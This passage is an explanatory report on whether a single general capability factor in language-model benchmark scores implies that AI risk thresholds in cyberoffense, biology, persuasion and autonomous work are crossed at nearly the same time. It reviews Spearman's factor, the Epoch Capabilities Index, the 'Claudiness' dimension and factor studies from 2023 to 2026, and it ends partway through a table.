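# Whether a general capability factor makes AI risk thresholds arrive together

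## What a general factor and a risk threshold are

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are scored on many standard tests (benchmarks) in subjects such as mathematics, programming and biology. A model that beats its rivals in one subject usually beats them in the others too, so many researchers suspect that one underlying quantity, a *general capability factor*, accounts for much of the difference between models. AI companies have also set *risk thresholds*, which are levels of skill in dangerous areas such as hacking and biological weapons at which they judge stronger safeguards necessary. If a single factor drives all these skills, models might reach the thresholds in several areas almost at once.

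If models reach the thresholds for different risks together, the first alarming result in one area leaves little time to prepare for the others. If they reach them far apart, it may leave months or years. Preparing for one risk only partly prepares for others. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft helps prevent any misuse a thief might intend, but a filter that catches questions about pathogens won't stop someone who wants help breaking into a power company. Even within one area, there can be little warning. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were nearing its "High" level for biological risk, and in July, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it released one that it rated High.

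### Risk domains and thresholds

A *risk domain* is an area in which AI skill could cause severe harm. The four that matter most for this question are cyberoffense, biology, persuasion and autonomous work. In cyberoffense, a worrying task would be finding an unreported flaw in a bank's software and writing a program that exploits it. In biology, it would be guiding someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. In persuasion, it would be running a campaign of tailored messages that swings an election. In autonomous work, it would be carrying an AI research project from first idea to finished result over several days without supervision. Ordinary coding is not a risk domain, though much of cyberoffense and autonomous work consists of it.

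A *threshold* is a level of skill in one risk domain at which a company or government says stronger safeguards are needed. It is usually described in words. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Biology thresholds tend to refer to *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lower biology threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons.

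Companies write most of these thresholds themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies and that nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. Governments have so far mostly told companies to have thresholds and let them decide the content. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

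AI companies' policies don't all cover the same risks. Biological weapons, cyberoffense and automated AI research are the most common subjects in the policies that METR compared, while persuasion and autonomous replication (a model copying itself across servers and earning money to keep itself running) appear in only some. Google DeepMind has a category for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the company's threshold system and made long-range autonomy a research subject without its own threshold. A domain without a threshold can't be included in a comparison of crossing dates, however capable models become.

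The *crossing date* is the date on which the first model reaches a given threshold. Somebody has to judge whether a model has reached it, using tests that capture the threshold imperfectly. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In its August cybersecurity announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical. The public record mostly holds the dates on which companies declared a threshold reached, or stopped being confident that it wasn't, so the true crossing may have come earlier or later.

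### From test scores to a factor

An example with four invented models and three invented tests can show how to extract a general factor from a table of scores. In this example, developers released the models in alphabetical order.

| | Coding | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Model B | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Model C | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Model D | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| *Loading on the first component* | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

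The *correlation* between two tests is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the scores move together. For scores $x$ on one test and $y$ on another,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. In coding, the four models lie −30, −10, 10 and 30 points from the average. In biology they lie −30, 10, −10 and 30 points from it. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding up gives 1,600, the bottom of the fraction comes to 2,000, and the correlation is 0.8. Coding and persuasion also correlate at 0.8, biology and persuasion at only 0.4. All three numbers are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold.

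A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. To find the weights, one rescales the tests so that each has the same average and spread, then takes the first eigenvector of the table of correlations. Here the weights are 0.64 for coding and 0.54 for each of the other two tests, and the sum captures 78% of the variation. This is well above the minimum of 33%, which three uncorrelated tests would give.

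A test's *loading* is how strongly its scores move with the general factor, measured here by their correlation with the first component. The word sometimes refers instead to the component's weights, which are proportional to these correlations and so rank the tests in the same order. The *residual* is the part of a model's score that the factor does not predict. Model B is weak overall, and its score on the component predicts about 51 in biology and 31 in persuasion. It scored 70 and 10, so its residuals are +19 and −21. A developer that prioritized biology and ignored persuasion might produce a model like that.

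The tables for real models are much bigger and are missing many scores, but the idea is the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, places models on a single scale fitted to their scores on about 40 benchmarks.

### Spearman's factor, and what a factor is

The method comes from a 1904 study of schoolchildren, *General Intelligence*, by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. He compared pupils' standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school with their musical talent and how finely they could tell two tones apart. Every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.40 between musical talent and pitch discrimination to 0.83 between Classics and French. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination.

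Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental skills correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for Classics, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for telling weights apart. These correlations would now be called loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between pupils in that skill that the common factor accounts for, about half for music.

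Spearman's evidence was thin by modern standards. His main results for pitch rest on 22 pupils, and his correction was rough enough to produce a correlation of 1.04 at one point, although no true correlation can exceed 1. But the basic pattern has held up very well. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that the general factor, or *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human intelligence tests. Spearman also noticed that closely related subjects share something beyond the general factor. About a quarter of what his two Latin exercises had in common, he estimated, was not shared with the French ones. Coding and cyberoffense might have a similar extra overlap.

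A general factor might cause the scores or only summarise them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. A factor analysis of readings from mediocre thermometers in many places will yield one factor, temperature, which causes every reading. An economic index also reduces many numbers to one, but no company does well because its index is high. Correlations alone cannot show which kind of factor one has found. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a model in which separate skills strengthen each other as they grow can imply exactly the same correlations as a model with a single common cause.

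Spearman tested classmates, whereas language models are released one after another, each built to beat the last. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this alone raises the correlations between test scores, because later models are better than earlier ones at everything.

Whether the general factor causes skills to improve together or only summarizes the fact that they do matters for safety. If it is a cause, a developer who improves a model's coding will also improve its biology, intentionally or not. If it is a summary, the skills go together because developers happen to work on all of them, and past correlations could weaken as soon as priorities change. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these two possibilities "deep" and "contingent", and acknowledges that benchmark scores look much the same in both.

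How developers train models gives some reason to expect a mixture. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. Because the writing covers nearly every subject, pretraining is the natural place to look for a common cause.

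In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Developers choose the tasks, and success is easiest to reward where a computer can check the answer, as it can with most code and much mathematics. This stage is therefore a plausible source of residuals, unless what a model learns from coding tasks also helps it with everything else.

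A model's *time horizon* is a measure of its ability to work autonomously. It is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person four hours, however quickly the model itself works. The *doubling time* is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double.

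### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI capabilities advance together can mean that skills correlate across models, so a model that is better than others at coding tends also to be better at cyberoffense, biology, persuasion and autonomous work. It can also mean that models cross the risk thresholds in these domains at nearly the same date. People who worry about a general capability factor often infer the second claim from the first, which does not imply it.

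In the invented table, all the correlations are positive, and one component captures 78% of the variation. If the risk threshold is 60 points on every test, model B reaches it in biology, model C in coding, and model D in persuasion. The first and last crossings are two months apart if developers release a model every month, and two years apart if they release one a year. A correlation doesn't reflect how often developers release models or where companies have set their thresholds.

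If several thresholds were crossed within a few weeks, that would not prove there was a general factor either, though a general factor could explain it. According to Anthropic's policy, AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in the policy "develop very quickly". Skill in one domain would then cause the other thresholds to be crossed sooner and closer together, even if skills had correlated only weakly until then.

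## One large and one small dimension in Epoch AI's benchmark data

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on very different ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI took 17 benchmarks from its public database (15 according to its notes on method), choosing them so that every pair had at least five models in common. It ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings for each pair. The median correlation was 0.73.

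Ranks make more sense than raw scores here. Scores bunch up near 0% when a test is too hard for current models and near 100% when it is too easy, so a ten-point gain means different things at different places on the scale.

Epoch then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding almost as well as a second coding test would. The gap is somewhat wider when the correlations are squared to give the variation in ranks that two benchmarks share, which is about 62% within a category and 46% across categories.

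These numbers are rough. When two benchmarks share only five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, and pooling models released years apart raises all the correlations. The categories are also a matter of judgement. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, an exploratory analysis of 27 benchmarks from the same database, grouped them by which models did well on them. It put chess puzzles with software and office tasks, and competition mathematics with a game of guessing where a photograph was taken. Some of these groupings are probably noise, because many pairs of benchmarks in that analysis also had few models in common.

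### How Epoch fits the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this shared ranking into a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method to get around a practical problem. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so an old model and a new one may never have taken the same test. Their solution resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

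$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. Multiplying this gap by WeirdML's slope gives 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−0.37), or 59%. On ARC-AGI the product is 0.97 and the expected score is 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

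Capabilities, difficulties and slopes aren't observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all three from the benchmark scores. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard algorithm then adjusted them all at once to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

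The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its published index. It puts the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162. The best models have gained roughly 14 points a year since September 2024.

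The index has grown since the 2025 paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, then rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and known errors in the questions don't lower a model's score. The formula hasn't changed, but the fit is now Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability instead of a single best one. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

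### One dimension by assumption

The formula contains a single capability number for each model, so the fit will produce one whatever the data look like. Even if skill in coding and skill in biology were completely unrelated, the procedure would give every model a capability somewhere between its two skills, and one could still plot the results as a rising line. The evidence for a general factor is therefore how well the single number predicts the scores, not the existence of the index. If the skills were unrelated, the predictions would be poor and the residuals large.

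Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't capture what models can do, and that they chose it because it was the simplest thing to try. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This exception is a problem for risk thresholds, since a model built for biology could be dangerous in biology and still have an unremarkable ECI.

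A model can have uneven scores even if a single dimension describes general capability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. In the index, differences in test difficulty account for most gaps of this kind. The gap would be evidence against a single dimension only if GPT-5 mini did much worse on FrontierMath than other models of the same general capability.

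By this standard the fit is good. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because Ho and colleagues tested the predictions on the same 1,324 scores they had used for fitting, and the model had about 250 adjustable numbers. In Epoch's correlation study, the median correlation between the ECI and the individual benchmarks was 0.90, which is also inflated because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks. Even so, the lowest correlation was 0.46.

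A fairer check uses a test that was not among the 38. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models that had both, and used the rest for validation. The $R^2$ was 0.85. Single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. The general capability score therefore predicts results on at least one test outside the fit, but that test resembles many of the benchmarks in the index, since both are mostly about software. Epoch has since added the time horizons to the index, so they can't serve as an outside check on the current version.

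Ho and colleagues also looked at where the predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, the index predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, the photograph-guessing game, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse, so the errors differ by company in a way that pure noise would not produce.

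### "Claudiness"

In November 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis, which allows for a second dimension, on the data behind the index. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score where a model had been run at several reasoning settings.

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and this one had many missing scores. Burnham first applied a logit transformation, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. He then filled each gap with an average of the five nearest neighbours in the data, giving closer ones more weight. Filling gaps can distort the results. When missing scores in the clustering analysis were first replaced with an average score, the benchmarks ended up grouped by which models had taken them rather than by what they tested. Burnham's method is more careful,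 but it still estimates each missing score from similar cases, which could make the data seem more orderly than they are.

The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The table below gives its weights for some benchmarks, along with the main weights of the second component. A dash means the benchmark is not among those that make up roughly 80% of that component's total weight.

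| Benchmark | Task | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 | – |
| Aider polyglot | Coding exercises in several languages | 0.29 | – |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.28 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 0.23 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 | −0.26 |
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated firm | – | 0.42 |
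| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | – | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | – | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | – | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | – | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall, from a picture | – | −0.28 |

Seven more benchmarks have weights between 0.22 and 0.27 on the first component. They include a set of trick questions, a collection of games and a test of computer-aided design. No subject dominates, as one would expect of a general capability factor.

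The second component puzzled Burnham. It seemed to describe a model that was good at agentic tasks (ones in which the model takes many steps by itself, such as operating a computer) but bad at vision and, for some reason, mathematics. A colleague recognized it as Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI's: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini. Both groups contain models from 2024 and 2025, so the component does not simply measure age. Burnham named it "Claudiness".

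Claudiness is a small effect. Burnham used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random tables of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The misses on SWE-bench and GeoBench also point to Claudiness, as does a later analysis with newer models. Without this further evidence, it would be reasonable to ignore the effect. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the later analysis, calculated separate indexes from the software and mathematics benchmarks. Claude models were above their general level in software in most generations, including recent ones. In mathematics they were below it, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point.

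A developer's priorities therefore seem to affect the scores, and Burnham counts this as slight evidence that capabilities rise together because companies work on all of them. Claudiness also matters more for autonomous work than its size suggests. Four of its seven main weights are on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of actions, and none of those four is among the main weights of the general component. Long tasks of this kind may depend less on general capability than exam questions do, or too few models may have taken those tests for the analysis to tell.

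*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, splits the scores further, rating each model on four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. This predicts left-out scores much better than a version with a single axis. But the table of scores is only 6% full, and without extra assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, repeated runs settled on different axes. The table also includes human test-takers, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the need for extra axes therefore comes from putting people and models on the same scale, and is weak evidence of how models differ from one another.

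### Which risk domains the benchmarks cover

A principal component analysis can find a skill only if several tests measure it. If a table contains one test of hacking and thirty of other things, anything specific to hacking ends up in that test's residual, where it can't be distinguished from noise. The lack of a separate "cyberoffense" or "biology" component in Burnham's analysis would be evidence against such distinct skills only if the data contained several tests of each.

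The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used included only one dedicated hacking test, Cybench, a collection of security-competition problems. The current list also has ExploitBench, in which models write attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index has "almost no" cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. The Cyber ECI can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but it can't show whether hacking skill has grown faster than general capability over the years, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace.

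The benchmarks test biology as book knowledge. GPQA Diamond, which has the largest weight on the general component, consists of questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and several older benchmarks test school or university science. This is decent evidence that a model's knowledge of biology rises with its other skills. None of the benchmarks measures uplift, such as whether a person could grow a virus in a laboratory with the model's help.

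Autonomous work has the best coverage, with the office and desktop tasks, METR's time horizons, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses long freelance-style projects. Even here, a high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model can do the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

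Persuasion is nearly absent from Epoch's benchmark data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that relies on the ECI, describes the index's benchmarks as covering coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Writing is the closest of these to persuasion, but the creative-writing benchmark on Epoch's list scores stories against a rubric and doesn't measure whether a text changes a reader's mind.

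The gaps follow from how Epoch chooses benchmarks. It looks for tests that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Each must produce a score between 0 and 1, and the ones Epoch runs itself must also be easy to run. A persuasion experiment needs hundreds of people whose opinions can be measured before and after, and a laboratory trial needs volunteers, equipment and weeks of time. No one will repeat either for 264 models, so the skills that take the most resources to test are the most likely to be missing from the general factor.

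Filling these gaps by assumption would be a mistake. Spearman could not have known that telling weights apart would have a much lower loading than Classics without testing his pupils on both. Persuasion and help with laboratory work might each follow the general factor as closely as coding does, or hardly at all. Burnham suggests testing the idea on a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether its scores line up with general capability. But he points out that outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

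## Factor studies of language models from 2023 to 2026

Researchers have looked for a general capability factor in several other collections of models and tests, and have found one, two, three or five factors, depending on the study. In all of these studies, models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so the results disagree less than they seem to. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the models, tests and methods used.

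The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable. Principal component analysis, which Greg Burnham applied to Epoch AI's data, describes all the variation in the scores, including noise and variation specific to single tests. Factor analysis describes only the variation the tests share, so it usually gives the first dimension a somewhat smaller share of the total. Some researchers report a factor's share of all the variation, while others report its share of the common variation, which is a larger percentage.

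### One factor or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an early factor study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, on 29 models, from the original GPT-3 of 2020 to models from early 2023. The scores came from 27 tasks in the HELM benchmark collection, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A rule that weighs fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, such as summarising news articles (33% of the variation); language modelling, such as predicting the next words of a tweet (31%); and reasoning, such as solving mathematical word problems (17%). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

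The three-factor model fitted poorly, which is unsurprising because there were almost as many tasks as models. A second method gave nearly the same factors, but it used the same 29 models. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored above 3, while the next best model scored about 1. Without those two, the analysis might not have found a separate reasoning factor.

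Models given instruction tuning, extra training that teaches them to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single factor can't represent a change that improves one skill and harms another. However, some of the worst language-modelling scores came from very small instruction-tuned models, and Burnell and colleagues suggest those models may have been too small to tune without damage.

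*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. The researchers started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, more than general intelligence usually does in people.

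But one factor alone did not fit these scores well either. Ilić and Gignac had to add a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, plus extra links between three pairs of very similar tests, such as two history tests that correlated at 0.97. Nine of the 12 tests were sets of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. One set, which mixed computer security with marketing and general trivia, correlated at 0.98 with a set of health questions. This suggests that a model's factual knowledge grows in many fields together, but it is very weak evidence about hacking or laboratory work.

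Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models' scores on ten newer and harder benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a high loading on it. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had the highest loading at 0.94, and two coding benchmarks had 0.93 and 0.92. Loadings were lower for command-line work (0.83) and simulated customer service (0.82). Based on the squared loadings, the factor accounts for 89% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores but 67% in simulated customer service, which takes many steps. Burnham's analysis of the Epoch data showed hints of a similar pattern.

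In the same paper, scores on one test hardly followed the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, picture puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' averages on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved about 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. People average 81%. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and two other tests in the paper, card sorting and tracking hidden tokens, gave more conventional results. Still, if half of the ten standard benchmarks had been picture puzzles, the factor would probably have been much smaller.

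### Models with several dimensions

The largest sample, 4,395 open models, is in Kearns's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns analysed the models' scores on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including counting objects, recognising sarcasm, and working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. Kearns kept five factors. On the raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variation, and models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on it.

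Kearns suspected that this "general" factor was just model size. To test this, Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores along S-shaped curves. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been an illusion.

The thesis's own results undercut this explanation. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped curves while leaving size out of the statistical model, and the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling broke up the large factor, and including size made almost no difference. Removing the effect of size directly from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Even if size did explain the whole factor, the factor would still be real, because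 larger models would be better at everything and size would be a common cause of their skills.

Two factors that explain 41% and 36% of the variance may also describe much the same pattern as one factor that explains 72%. Factor analysis places the models in a space with several dimensions, but it doesn't determine where to draw the axes. If skill in logic and skill in parsing rise together, a researcher can draw two correlated axes, one for each skill, or one general axis and a smaller one for the difference between them. Both choices can fit the scores equally well.

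The model size at which each capability appears is the more useful finding for risk thresholds. In Kearns's final model, the first capability covers counting and simple parsing, and it improves even among small language models. The second, which includes logic and sarcasm, improves at larger sizes. The third involves tracking a situation over several steps and appears mostly in the largest models. The three correlate because they all depend on size, but a developer building larger and larger models would reach them one after another.

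The four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a similar sequence in newer models. On the scientific knowledge axis, which draws on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, every model since 2023 scores above all the human comparison groups, including committees of experts. On the axis for long practical tasks, the best models only reached the level of a skilled generalist around the summer of 2026. The exact gap is very uncertain because four of the ten runs of the analysis put the human groups at different levels, which changes some dates by months and others by years.

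The four-axis index also assumes that a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Its developers tried a version in which a test requires every skill at once, but the calculation did not converge. That version may better describe some dangerous tasks. For example, a model guiding someone through making a pathogen would need to know the biology and also notice what has gone wrong in the laboratory, and extra knowledge may not make up for failing to notice mistakes.

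### Why the number of factors varies

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with 65.6%, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
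| Kearns, raw scores | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the common variation |
| Kearns, rescaled scores and size | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis with size as a cause | Five factors, the largest with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | One component with 90% |

The factors a study finds depend heavily on the tests it uses. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor partly because HELM included four language-modelling tests. Ilić and Gignac's knowledge tests were so similar that they were bound to group together.

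Adding a single benchmark can change the result considerably, as in Krakauer's data. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores were missing, so each analysis could only use models with scores on every benchmark it included. With four benchmarks and 22 models, the first component captured 93% of the variation. With a fifth benchmark, 19 models remained and the figure was 90%. With a sixth, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), only nine models remained and the figure fell to 62%. The weight of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 0.45 to 0.20. It isn't clear how much of this change came from the new benchmark and how much from losing ten models.

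The correlation between tests also depends on the range of models sampled. If a sample contains both very weak and very strong models, almost any two tests will correlate, because the weak models fail both and the strong ones pass both. Among models of similar strength, specialised skills and noise account for more of the differences in scores.

Finally, researchers use different rules to decide how many factors to keep. The result of parallel analysis, which Burnham also used, depends on sample size. With thousands of models, chance produces only tiny factors, so small real ones pass the test, which is one reason Kearns kept five. For Ilić and Gignac, parallel analysis indicated one factor, but their one-factor model fitted badly. They note that the method picks the wrong number about a quarter of the time.

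The number of factors is therefore weak evidence about how AI capabilities work. The size of the first dimension is more informative, but it also has a problem.

### How a shared trend can create a correlation

Among children aged five to eleven, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because both increase with age. A general factor could appear in language models' test scores for the same reason. If developers improve every skill every year, later models will be better at all of them, and the skills will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

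Suppose coding and biology scores each rise by 20 points a year for four years, and developers release models at a steady rate. Each score also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. This noise is independent between the two subjects, so a model that is unusually good at coding for its release date is no more likely than any other to be unusually good at biology.

Over four years the trend covers 80 points. The variance of a quantity spread evenly over a range is the square of the range divided by 12, so the trend contributes a variance of 80²/12 = 533 to each skill. The noise adds 5² = 25. Since the two skills share the trend but not the noise, their correlation is

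$$r = \frac{533}{533+25} \approx 0.96$$

Among models released within one quarter, the trend covers 5 points and contributes a variance of 5²/12 = 2.1. The correlation therefore falls to 2.1/(2.1 + 25), or about 0.08, even though the skills haven't changed.

This is the main statistical objection to general factors in pooled data. In this example, the passage of time is the only common cause behind a correlation of 0.96 that looks like overwhelming evidence of a general factor.

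Krakauer tested how much of the real factor comes from the trend over time. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line through the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

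The fall would have been far larger if real models were like the invented ones. With five unrelated tests, the first component would explain 20% of the variance in a very large sample. Krakauer shuffled the 19 models' scores at random to see how large it could get by chance, and it stayed below about 41% in 95% of the shuffles. So models that are ahead of their time on one of these benchmarks tend to be ahead on the others.

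The 77% may still be somewhat too high. Benchmark scores usually follow S-shaped curves, so removing a straight-line trend leaves part of the effect of time in the data. If several benchmarks' curves bend at about the same time, the remaining variation will correlate. But there is other evidence that time isn't the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac selected their models from a pool of 2,415, the middle half of which were submitted within about 99 days of one another, and the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.73. Those models varied greatly in size, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor. Differences in size may therefore make scores correlate among models submitted within a few months of one another, as progress does over several years, but a developer can change a model's size directly.

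### The rise and possible fall of the general factor

Krakauer also split the models into four periods and analysed each separately. The main analysis used four benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, a set of school arithmetic problems and one of competition mathematics problems. A second analysis added GPQA Diamond where there were enough scores.

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
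|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
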